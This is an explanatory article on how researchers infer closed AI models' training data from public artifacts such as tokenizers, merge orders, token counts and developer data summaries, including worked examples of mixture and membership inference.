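# What public artifacts of closed AI models reveal about their training data

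## What can outsiders see of a closed model, and what do they want to know?

A closed language model is one that anyone can use but whose developer keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training) and training data private. Developers still publish or expose several artifacts shaped by the training data, and researchers use these to make inferences about the data.

For example, OpenAI published GPT-4o's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units, called tokens, that the model reads and writes. Software learns a tokenizer's vocabulary from a large body of text, and GPT-4o's vocabulary contains whole phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, reported them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*. Cai could find them without access to OpenAI's data because the tokenizer was public. A journalist quoted in Language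 Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* wrote that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites. GPT-4o itself may not have learned from those pages, since OpenAI could have removed the spam after it built the tokenizer.

### What developers say about their data

California and the EU both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). Developers also publish system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Neither the summaries nor the system cards contain much detail.

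OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, in part to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a paragraph on the data. It describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data that other models generated. It also names Anthropic's web crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff.

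The EU summaries are longer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a form with fixed boxes. OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the form's highest, open-ended band. The only dataset it named is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI listed types of site: patent and research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. It ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had licensed data commercially. Some answers are more informative. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex unless users opt out, and it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It dates its web crawling from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, to May 2026. It does not give the share of the data that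 comes from any language, subject or website.

Even the dates need interpreting. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection, while the developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Both dates may be right, because a company can collect worked coding problems in August without teaching the model anything about events that month.

Other companies' summaries describe sources no more specifically. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that it crawled from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of public online data. Google (2026) uses a single summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which grades these documents, gave a C to Google's summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model. AIAL took off points mainly for general answers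 where the form asks for detail, and observed that the text barely differs from the Gemini 3 Pro summary. Google scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* on the narrower question of which of its products supply the usage data it trains on.

### What developers expose, and why

Companies often publish the tokenizer of a model they otherwise keep closed, because they charge by the token and customers want to estimate and check their bills (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Data Mixture Inference*; Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*). A company that keeps its tokenizer private usually still reports how many tokens a request used.

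Some developers also return probabilities with the text. Programmers who build on a model use these to judge how confident it is in an answer or to rank several candidate answers. Every user receives the outputs, and an outsider can collect thousands of them.

The last artifact is the open-weight sibling, a model whose weights a company publishes while keeping its strongest models closed. How much a sibling reveals about the closed models depends on what they share. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the tokenizer of these two open-weight models extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so findings about the shared part of the vocabulary also apply to GPT-4o. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters for removing hazardous biological and similar material from the pretraining text. Findings about the text the siblings learned from are harder to apply to GPT-4o,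 because OpenAI describes that text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

Researchers sort these situations into three levels of access, none of which includes the training data. With black-box access, a person can only send prompts and read the answers. Gray-box access adds some internals, such as the tokenizer or the output probabilities, but not the weights. Some researchers count output probabilities as black-box. White-box access includes the weights. An outsider studying a closed model usually has black-box or gray-box access to it, and at best white-box access to a sibling model.

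### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using different material. Google says it pretrained Gemini 2.5 Flash on web documents, code, images, audio and video, then post-trained it on instructions paired with responses, records of human preferences, and examples of tool use.

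A model represents each token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each list has 2,880 numbers and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. The model stores these lists in two tables, one for input tokens and one for output tokens, which together make up about 1.16 billion of its 116.8 billion weights. Training adjusts the lists as the model processes text containing the tokens. If a token hardly ever appears in pretraining, its embedding contains little information about how people use it.

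At the output end, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Interfaces that expose these probabilities usually report them as logprobs, which are their natural logarithms. A token with probability 0.9 has a logprob of about −0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a logprob of about −6.9. The logprobs of the tokens in a passage add up to the logprob of the whole passage. Since pretraining raises the probability of the text it uses, an unusually high total can be a sign that the model was trained on the passage, but it can also mean that the passage is easy to predict.

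### How a tokenizer records frequency

Nearly all current tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a procedure simple enough to run by hand. Take this invented text of eleven words:

*the bet he bet the best bet the best bet bet*

BPE first splits the text into words, and no token may cross from one word into the next. It then breaks each word into its smallest units, which in real tokenizers are bytes, the units in which computers store text. In plain English, each letter is one byte. Next it counts every neighbouring pair, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again.

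| Merge | Pair counts before the merge | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b+e 7, e+t 5, h+e 4, t+h 3, e+s 2, s+t 2 | be |
| 2 | be+t 5, h+e 4, t+h 3, be+s 2, s+t 2 | bet |
| 3 | h+e 4, t+h 3, be+s 2, s+t 2 | he |
| 4 | t+he 3, be+s 2, s+t 2 | the |

The merge list records these joins in order: b+e, be+t, h+e, t+he. To tokenize new text, software applies the same merges in the same order, so "then" becomes two tokens, "the" and "n", while "hens" becomes three, "he", "n" and "s".

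Replacing three of the five instances of "bet" with "the" keeps the text at eleven words but changes the merge order. The pair h+e now merges first with a count of 7, t+he follows with 6, and b+e drops to third with 4. Someone who saw only the two merge lists could tell which text used "the" more often and which used "bet" more often.

They could not read off the counts, though, because a merge list gives only an order. It shows that be+t was more frequent than h+e at the second step of the first example, but not by how much. Interpreting the order also requires replaying the merges. In the first text, e+t starts with a count of 5, ahead of h+e, but it never enters the list because the first merge joins every "e" in "bet" to the "b".

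The same reasoning works on real tokenizers. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break. Hayase and colleagues point out that this pair must have been the most frequent in the data after 51 merges, and since lines ending in semicolons are typical of several programming languages, the data must have contained a good deal of code. A single token for a long Chinese phrase is even stronger evidence of repetition. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a phrase of several characters becomes one token only after a series of merges, each of which had to join the most frequent pair at that point.

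### Three bodies of data

All of this concerns the text used to train the tokenizer. That text, the pretraining data and the data for later training can all differ, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the others.

Tong and colleagues call tokenizer data "typically representative" of pretraining data, and list LLaMA, Gemini, Nemotron and DeepSeek as models whose tokenizers came from their own pretraining data. Hayase and colleagues are more careful. They say the two match "ideally", because a tokenizer that does not fit the pretraining text encodes it poorly. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the two close, though they don't have to.

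Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3. It had built that tokenizer from WebText, which was only one of the datasets that went into GPT-3. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own, so most of Llama 3's merge list reflects OpenAI's data, not Meta's. A reused tokenizer may also be years older than the model, in which case it can't reveal anything about data the developer collected after the tokenizer was built.

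The data used to build a tokenizer differs even more from the data used in later training. Preference records and graded coding problems affect how the model answers, but they may never be used to build the tokenizer. A habit in a model's outputs could come from earlier or later training, and it is often impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

### Four claims that need different evidence

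People who argue about training data tend to run together four claims.

A claim about the mixture of a model's training data is about proportions, such as how much of the data was English, Chinese or code. Many different collections of documents could have the same proportions. A claim about membership is that a particular dataset or text was in the data. A claim about source also identifies where the developer got its copy. A claim about conduct is that the developer used the material knowingly or unlawfully.

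The gambling tokens are good evidence that the training mixture, or at least the tokenizer's data, contained a lot of repetitive Chinese spam. But they are weak evidence that it included any particular gambling site, since advertisers paste the same phrases across many sites. Nothing in a vocabulary shows what OpenAI's staff knew. The AI Incident Database attributes the tokens to inadequate cleaning, which suggests that nobody checked the data.

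The difference between membership and source matters most for books. If a model reproduces a page of a novel word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that page. But the page could have come from a pirated e-book, a licensed copy or a fan site that quotes the passage at length, and the model's output would be the same in each case. Whether the developer broke the law can depend on which copy it used, how it got that copy and where it did the training. Establishing those facts requires contracts, download logs or testimony.

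### How researchers score a test of membership

Membership is the claim that researchers have studied most formally. Membership inference means deciding whether a given text or dataset was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Tong and colleagues trace the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitations of a target model, some with a certain record and some without it, and checked which group the target resembled. This is harder with large language models because they train on each text only a few times among trillions of tokens, so a single text leaves a faint trace. Many recent tests therefore pool the evidence from all the texts in a dataset to determine whether the dataset as a whole was a member.

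A typical test produces a score, and the tester labels anything above a chosen threshold a "member". The test's performance is measured by its true positive rate, which is the share of members it correctly labels, and its false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members.

Suppose a test gives three members scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the test correctly identifies two of the three members but wrongly labels one non-member as a member. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes that error, but the test then identifies only one member.

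To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

That toy figure is close to a real one. The best result that Tong and colleagues highlight for a tokenizer of 200,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4o's, is an AUC of 0.771. They built the tokenizer, so they knew which datasets had gone into it. An AUC of that size means the test detects a real signal. But two tests with the same AUC can differ widely in how many non-members they wrongly flag as members at the threshold used in practice.

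Measuring a test's false positive rate requires texts that the developer certainly did not train on, and these are hard to find for a closed model. Texts written after the training cutoff are the obvious candidates, but they also differ from older texts in subject and vocabulary, so the test may only distinguish new writing from old.

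## What does a tokenizer reveal about the mix of languages, code and books?

A merge list records which pair of tokens was the most frequent at each step of building a tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues showed that thousands of these records together are enough to estimate what share of the tokenizer's data was English, French, code or books. They call this data mixture inference. Membership tests, such as those of Tong and colleagues, instead try to determine whether a particular dataset was included.

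### How merge order limits the possible mixtures

Besides the merge list, the method needs a list of categories that together cover the developer's data, and a sample of text from each. An outsider can take these samples from other sources, as long as they are similar enough to the developer's text that a token pair common in the French sample, for example, was also common in the developer's French.

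The outsider then replays the merges on the samples. Before each merge, software counts how often every neighbouring pair occurs per million bytes of each sample. Call the unknown share of the first category α₁, the share of the second α₂, and so on, and write c₁(p) for the count of pair p in the first sample. The frequency of p in the developer's mixture should then be about α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …, which is an average of the sample counts weighted by the shares. If the tokenizer merged pair m at this step, m must have been at least as frequent as every rival pair p:

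α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

The outsider knows all the counts, so each inequality rules out some combinations of shares. An example with two categories and invented counts shows how quickly the range narrows.

| Pair | Count per million bytes of English | Count per million bytes of Python |
|---|---|---|
| A (two spaces) | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| B ("t" and "h") | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| C (two underscores) | 0 | 38,000 |

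Suppose the tokenizer merged A first and B second, and let x be Python's share of the mixture. A appears 2,000(1 − x) + 60,000x times per million bytes, or 2,000 + 58,000x, and B appears 30,000 − 22,000x times. Since the tokenizer merged A first, 2,000 + 58,000x must be at least 30,000 − 22,000x, so x is at least 0.35. Comparing A with C doesn't narrow the range further, because A is more frequent than C whatever the value of x.

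The three pairs have no characters in common, so merging A leaves the counts of B and C unchanged. B was merged next, ahead of C, so its count, 30,000 − 22,000x, is at least C's count, 38,000x, and x is at most 0.5. The first two merges therefore place the Python share between 35% and 50%. If C had come second instead of B, the share would have been at least 50%.

### Allowing for imperfect samples

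Real samples never match the developer's data exactly, so the inequalities can contradict each other. Suppose the Python sample came from programmers who indent with tabs, so that it contained pair A only 30,000 times per million bytes. The mixture would have to be at least 56% Python for A to be more common than B, but at most 20% Python for A to be more common than C, so no mixture would satisfy both conditions.

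Hayase and colleagues handle this with slack variables, which are extra quantities that make up any shortfall. Each merge step t gets a slack v(t), and each rival pair p gets a slack v(p):

v(t) + v(p) + α₁c₁(m) + α₂c₂(m) + … ≥ α₁c₁(p) + α₂c₂(p) + …

A large v(t) suggests that the merged pair was more common in the developer's data than in the samples. A large v(p) suggests that the samples contain too much of the rival pair. Any mixture is possible with enough slack, so the method picks the shares that need the least total slack. In the tab example, the answer is 50% Python. At that share, A occurs 16,000 times per million bytes and B and C occur 19,000 times each, so a slack of 3,000 on the first merge fixes both failures. Every other share needs more slack. The poor sample has moved the estimate to the edge of the range that the correct counts allowed.

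This is a linear program, meaning that the inequalities and the total to minimise are all weighted sums. Standard software routinely solves linear programs, but this one is enormous. Each merge adds one inequality for every possible rival pair, so the number of inequalities grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even after the researchers limited the analysis to the early part of the merge list, the program could have tens of billions of inequalities.

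Most of those inequalities make no difference, because most rival pairs are far too rare to compete. The researchers therefore add constraints lazily:

1. Start by guessing that all categories have equal shares and that no slack is necessary.
2. Replay the merges and find the inequalities that this guess violates.
3. Solve a small linear program that contains only those inequalities, which gives a new guess.
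4. Check the new guess against the full set, add whatever it violates, and solve again.
5. Stop when a guess violates nothing.

The final guess is also the best solution to the full problem. A program with fewer constraints never needs more slack than the full one, so if its solution also satisfies the missing constraints, no better solution exists. Checking 30,000 merges typically takes less than ten seconds, because a merge usually changes a few hundred counts at most and the software keeps rival pairs sorted by estimated frequency, stopping at the first one that satisfies its inequality. The full calculation took a few minutes for easy cases and up to a day for commercial tokenizers.

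### Tests on known mixtures

To measure accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained their own tokenizers on known mixtures. For each setting, they used 100 tokenizers, each trained on 10 GB of text with randomly drawn categories and shares. They then estimated the shares from the merge lists and from samples of up to 1 GB per category. The samples came from the same collections as the training text, though not necessarily from the same documents.

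They compared the results with random guessing and with two simpler methods. One uses encoding efficiency, because a tokenizer should need fewer tokens for the kinds of text that were common in its data. The other, token classification, assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it occurs most often and counts the tokens in each category.

The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a value lower by 1 means a squared error ten times smaller.

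| Training data | Random guessing | Encoding efficiency | Token classification | Merge order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | −1.39 | −2.02 | −2.12 | −7.30 |
| 10 languages | −1.84 | −2.29 | −2.55 | −7.66 |
| 112 languages | −3.82 | −4.15 | −4.46 | −7.69 |
| 5 programming languages | −1.39 | −2.54 | −1.92 | −6.46 |
| 5 kinds of English text and code | −1.39 | −1.69 | −1.64 | −3.74 |

Taking square roots turns these figures into typical errors in percentage points. For ten languages, the merge-order method was off by about 0.015 points per language, compared with about 12 for random guessing and 5 to 7 for the simpler methods. In the last row, which separates web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, the typical error was about 1.3 points. Languages are easy to tell apart because they have distinct vocabularies, while an English book and an English web page use mostly the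 same words at different frequencies.

### What the method found in commercial tokenizers

The researchers then applied the method to ten tokenizers that companies and research groups had released. They used 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four kinds of English text (web, books, academic papers and Wikipedia) and code. Some merge lists needed cleaning first. The first 1,395 merges in the list for Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, only join line breaks, tabs and spaces. Someone appears to have added them by hand, so they are not evidence of what was frequent in the tokenizer's training data.

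The estimates below are percentages of the tokenizer's data, measured in bytes. The last column is part of the English figure.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages | English books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 62.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama | 49.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 (merges added by Meta) | 21.3 | 30.2 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
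| Mistral NeMo | 35.0 | 18.3 | 46.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemma | 45.7 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 17.4 |

Several of these results agree with what the developers disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English, and the estimate is 99.1% English. Mistral says its models handle English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, which are the top five languages in the estimate for its first tokenizer. The first model in the GPT-3.5 family was a coding model, which fits the rise in estimated code from 0.7% to 62.6%.

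Other results were new. Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about the data for its early models, and the estimate of 57.5% code was the first figure of its kind. The low share of non-English text may explain why Anthropic built a new tokenizer for Claude 3, a model it advertised as better in other languages. For GPT-4o, the method found 68 non-English languages that each made up at least 0.1% of the data, led by French at 2.9%, Russian and Spanish at 2.8% each, and Portuguese at 2.3%. Chinese made up only 0.8%, despite the long Chinese spam phrases in the vocabulary. These shares are measured in bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three, so the Chinese share would be even lower if measured in characters.

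### How much the choice of samples matters

The accuracy of the controlled tests depended on samples from the same collections used to train the tokenizers. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can take such samples, so Hayase and colleagues repeated the ten-language test, this time training the tokenizers on web pages but counting pairs in Wikipedia articles. The log error rose from −7.66 to −3.53, which means the typical error grew from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. The estimates were still far better than guessing. They are good enough to distinguish a tokenizer trained on 3% non-English text from one trained on 39%, but they give little support to a claim that a language's share was 0.4% rather than 0.6%.

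Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem. Larger samples always improved the estimates when the samples matched, but when they didn't, adding text helped up to a point and then made the estimates worse.

Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, such as Llama's, Gemma's and the first Mistral tokenizer, are also harder to analyse. In a separate test with ten languages, the log error was −4.09 for these tokenizers and −7.65 for byte-based ones. The researchers think this is because writing systems differ so much in size. In a language with thousands of characters, each pair of characters is relatively rare, so that language's merges come late in the list and have little influence on an analysis of the early part.

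The estimates are also less accurate when categories are missing. The researchers left between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages out of the calculation and measured the error on the rest. The error grew as more data was left out but stayed well below that of random guessing. Because the estimated shares must add up to 100%, text without its own category gets counted in the others. None of the 116 categories covers chat logs, subtitles, legal documents or books in languages other than English. If OpenAI had included a lot of film subtitles, the method would have counted them as web text, books or something else.

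In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that even a modest mismatch between the samples and a tokenizer's training data can skew the merge-order method's estimates. For tokenizers trained on equal shares of English, French, Chinese and Japanese, the method overestimated English and French and underestimated Chinese and Japanese, with an average relative error of 9%, even though the samples and the training data both came from large web collections. For an equal mix of web text, encyclopedic text or books, code and mathematics, it strongly overestimated web text, and the error was 15%.

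### A newer estimate from token numbers

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese model developer Alibaba, propose a different method. Each token in a BPE vocabulary has an ID number that follows the order in which merges created the tokens. Tokens with low IDs tend to be frequent and those with high IDs rare. The researchers trained tokenizers on text whose tokens they could count, then plotted each token's ID against its share of the text. The plots had much the same shape across languages and kinds of text.

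This makes it possible to estimate how common a token was in hidden data from its ID alone. Tokens with similar IDs can differ widely in frequency, so the method fits several trend lines at different heights on the plot. For each token, it averages the values on these lines, giving more weight to lines with many points nearby. To estimate the mixture, it divides each token's estimated share among the categories according to how often the token occurs in each category's sample, then adds up the shares for each category.

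On the equal four-language mixture, this reduced the relative error from 9% to about 3%. But equal mixtures may be an easy case. A harder test used SmolLM, a small open model whose developers published both the tokenizer and its data: 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic textbooks and similar text, and 1.6% Python. The error was about 6%, compared with 9% for the merge-order method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the uneven proportions. They could not check their results for the ChatGPT or DeepSeek tokenizers in the same way, because their developers have not released the data.

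An earlier method based on token IDs shows how widely estimates for a commercial tokenizer can differ. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) estimated that web pages related to a single adult-film performer made up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. Hayase and colleagues estimated that all Chinese text made up 0.8% of the tokenizer's data. If both figures are shares of the same total, pages related to one person would account for more than half of the Chinese text, which is hard to believe. At least one of the estimates is probably far off, and neither is precise enough to settle a dispute about fractions of a percent.

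### From the tokenizer to the model

Meta published the pretraining mixture of the first Llama model, so outsiders can compare it with the estimate for that model's tokenizer, which is rarely possible.

Meta reported 82% web text from two versions of Common Crawl, 4.5% each of GitHub code, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% scientific papers, and 2% questions and answers from Stack Exchange. From the tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% books, 19.2% code, 8% academic papers, 11.3% English web text and nearly 32% text in other languages. Even if all the text in other languages came from the web, the web's share would be only 43%. By contrast with the tokenizer estimate, Meta's reported mixture was mainly English, and the part it described as covering 20 languages was Wikipedia, which made up 4.5%.

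Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from different data, mostly books, because books use a more standard vocabulary than web pages. The method could also have caused the gap, since Llama's tokenizer is character-based and separating books from web pages is the method's hardest task. But typical errors in the controlled tests were one or two percentage points, while the Llama estimate is off by almost 19 points for books and at least 39 for web text. A real difference between the two datasets more likely explains most of the gap, although no test combined all the difficulties that Llama presents.

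A developer may have good reasons to train a tokenizer on a different mix of data from the model. Adding Polish or Ukrainian text gives those languages more tokens of their own, so text in them takes fewer tokens to process, even if they remain a small part of pretraining. A developer may also design a tokenizer with future models in mind, so Hayase and colleagues call it a leading indicator of the developer's priorities. But the mismatch can leave glitch tokens, which rarely appear in the model's training data and which the model then handles wrongly.

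An outsider who used Llama's tokenizer to estimate the share of books in its pretraining data would have gotten five times the published figure. Closed models have no published mixture to check such an estimate against. The estimate of 57.5% code for early Claude is reasonable evidence that Anthropic cared about encoding code efficiently, but much weaker evidence that more than half of Claude's pretraining data was code.

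The figures for books need particular caution because they could easily end up in a copyright dispute. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training data for every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's. OpenAI built that tokenizer from pages linked on Reddit and did not deliberately add books, although it reported finding some in the data. The 15.4% estimate for GPT-2 may mean that the data contained many more books than OpenAI noticed, or that the method mislabels carefully edited web prose as books. The similar results for ten tokenizers from different developers could reflect a common practice of using books or a systematic error in the method.

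### Which current tokenizers are public

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and *tcount* (2026), an offline token counter, offers exact counts for OpenAI models up to GPT-5. *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer* describes the file for GPT-5. Each line contains a token and its rank, which is both the token's ID and its place in the merge order. OpenAI introduced the same file with GPT-4o in 2024, so the estimate of 39% non-English text also applies to GPT-5's tokenizer, and the file cannot show how OpenAI changed its data between the two models.

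Google's case is less clear. *tcount* only approximates token counts for Gemini models, while a similar program, *token-count*, is advertised as exact. Gemini's tokenizer can also be studied indirectly through Gemma's, which is a subset of it. Hayase and colleagues think Google probably made the subset by cutting off the end of the merge list. If so, the early merges are identical, and the estimates for Gemma also hold for the Gemini tokenizer of that time.

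Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but has not published one for Claude 3 or later models. It offers a free service that counts the tokens in any text a customer submits, and outsiders have used this to rebuild much of the vocabulary.

### Rebuilding a hidden vocabulary from token counts

The first attempt used Claude's answers instead of the counting service. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (2024), Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network. Anthropic sent the reply one token at a time, so each piece that arrived was a token. They confirmed this by limiting the length of the reply. With a limit of one token, Claude returned "as", and with a limit of two, "asdf".

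Counting tokens is easier to do on a large scale. A message containing only the letter "a" counts as eight tokens, seven of which belong to the frame that Anthropic puts around every message. Any string that adds exactly one token to the frame should therefore be a token itself, but the frame appears larger when a message starts with a digit, and the service ignores line breaks at the end. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* describes how to avoid both problems by putting each candidate between two section signs (§) and subtracting the count for the two signs alone. The project checked 276,640 candidates this way and found 36,495 tokens.

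About 93% of those tokens came from trying out the vocabularies of other published tokenizers, including OpenAI's. This was efficient, but it biased the results toward tokens that Claude shares with GPT-4 and was likely to miss tokens that only Claude has. Only 3,156 of the tokens found contain characters outside the basic English set, but the project had checked only about 28,000 of 392,000 such candidates. The list therefore doesn't show that Claude 3's tokenizer data contained little Chinese or Arabic.

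A later, more complete reconstruction is *ctok*, an unofficial software package last updated in November 2026. It contains 48,813 vocabulary pieces for the models from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.6, and it reproduced Anthropic's token counts for all but one of 962,054 text samples in 350 languages. Its developers had used those samples to find the pieces, so a close match was expected, but the package also matched exactly on 272 test items they had held out.

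Anthropic changed the tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *ctok* lists only 15,283 pieces for the new tokenizer, which Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 also use. Anthropic said that the same text could now take between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.46 for the model's own system prompt and 1.08 for a 30-page PDF. These ratios don't by themselves show that the training data changed, because a vocabulary less than a third the size of the old one will need more tokens for most texts even if the data stays the same.

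### Can outsiders recover the merge order?

The method of Hayase and colleagues needs the order of the tokens, which the rebuilt vocabularies lack. An ordered vocabulary would be enough, because each token's merge can be worked out from the tokens before it. Token counts do not supply that order, and for many pairs they cannot.

In the worked example, the tokenizer learned to merge two spaces before it learned to merge "t" and "h". The order of these two merges set the lower limit of 35% Python. But the pairs have no characters in common, so a tokenizer that learned them in the opposite order would split every text the same way, and no number of queries could distinguish the two tokenizers.

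When pairs overlap, token counts can sometimes show which merge came first. Suppose "ab", "bc" and "cd" are tokens, but "abc", "bcd" and "abcd" are not. A tokenizer that merges "bc" first splits "abcd" into three tokens, "a", "bc" and "d". If it merges "ab" or "cd" first, the result is two tokens, "ab" and "cd". A count of three would therefore show that "bc" came first. The project that found the 36,495 tokens suggested that researchers might partly reconstruct the merge order from evidence about where tokens begin and end.

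The results from *ctok* make even this doubtful for Claude. The package ignores merge order and computes the smallest number of pieces that can cover the text. If Claude's tokenizer followed a merge list, it would sometimes use more tokens than this minimum, as in the three-token split of "abcd", and *ctok*'s count would be too low. *ctok* never gave too low a count in more than two million stored measurements for each of the two vocabularies. Claude's tokenizer therefore seems to use the fewest tokens possible, in which case its counts contain no information about merge order.

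An outsider can still use the two simpler methods from the controlled tests, since encoding efficiency requires only token counts and token classification requires only an unordered vocabulary. With ten languages, their estimates were typically off by 5 to 7 percentage points, about half the error of random guessing. Efficiency is a particularly rough guide because some languages are harder to compress than others. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) found that compression varied widely even among single-language tokenizers that the researchers had trained with the same software, amount of data and vocabulary size. Even after Hayase and colleagues corrected for such differences, languages with the same efficiency could differ as much as tenfold in their true share of the data.

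Other developers could hide their merge order without hiding their vocabulary. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) found that shuffling the merges damaged Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. A score for how closely the model's free writing resembled human text fell from 0.90 to 0.25. But when they discarded the merge list and always took the longest matching token from left to right, performance hardly changed, even without retraining. A company could therefore publish its vocabulary in random order and still let customers check their bills, provided it used the longest-match rule itself.

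## Can a tokenizer show that a particular website or kind of content was used?

OpenAI's vocabularies contain the token "davidjl", which Tong and colleagues attribute to a Reddit user. Hardly anyone else would write that string, so its presence suggests that OpenAI built the tokenizer partly from pages where this user's name appeared repeatedly. With membership inference, an outsider can use the same reasoning to test whether any given website was used. The main evidence is which tokens exist, whereas mixture inference relies on the order of the merges.

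### How one website can add a token

BPE keeps merging until the vocabulary is full, so a string has to be fairly common to become a token. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) describes this with a simple threshold model. In this model, a string becomes a token if it occurs at least θ times in the training data, where θ depends on vocabulary size.

Suppose a string becomes a token when its count in the data reaches a threshold θ, and that it occurs f times on the website in question and B times in the rest of the data. Its count is B + f if the developer included the site and B if not. The site therefore makes a difference only when B is below θ by f or less.

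An outsider doesn't know B but can estimate a range for it from other web text. This example uses an invented cooking forum and a threshold of 1,000, and assumes that every count within a range is equally likely.

| String | Uses on the forum | Uses elsewhere | Chance of a token without the forum | Chance with the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "recipe" | 600 | over 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| A busy member's username | 600 | 200 to 1,200 | 20% | 80% |
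| A rare ingredient | 50 | 200 to 1,200 | 20% | 25% |
| A word only members use | 600 | under 100 | 0% | 0% |

Finding "recipe" in the vocabulary is no evidence about the forum, because the word would be there anyway. The username is four times as likely to be a token if the developer used the forum, and the ingredient is only 1.25 times as likely. The members' own word can't reach the threshold even if the developer used the forum. The best evidence comes from strings that are rare elsewhere but frequent enough on the site for its text to bring them up to the threshold.

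To combine the strings, Jain and colleagues add up the logarithms of these ratios:

Λ = Σ log [ P(eᵢ | site used) / P(eᵢ | site not used) ]

Here eᵢ records whether string i is a token. If both the username and the ingredient are tokens, the ratios multiply to 4 × 1.25 = 5, and Λ is about 1.6. Someone who started with even odds would conclude there is a 5/6, or 83%, probability that the developer used the forum. A missing token is also evidence. If the username were not a token, its ratio would be 20% to 80%, or one quarter.

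The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that no other test based on the same observations finds more members at a given false positive rate. It applies here only if the observations are independent, and in a real tokenizer they are not. The vocabulary has a limited number of places, so including one token can keep another out. BPE also builds each long token from two shorter ones, so a rare username may add a rare fragment to the vocabulary, and counting both would count the same evidence twice.

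The threshold is also a simplification, because an earlier merge can use up the letters of a frequent pair, as happened with "et" in the eleven-word example. Jain and colleagues use the model to explain where the evidence lies and don't claim that it describes every BPE tokenizer exactly.

### A test on 4,133 websites

In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Tong and colleagues measured how well such tests perform on tokenizers they had trained themselves. They took about 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl. They trained the target tokenizers on a random half of the sites, called members.

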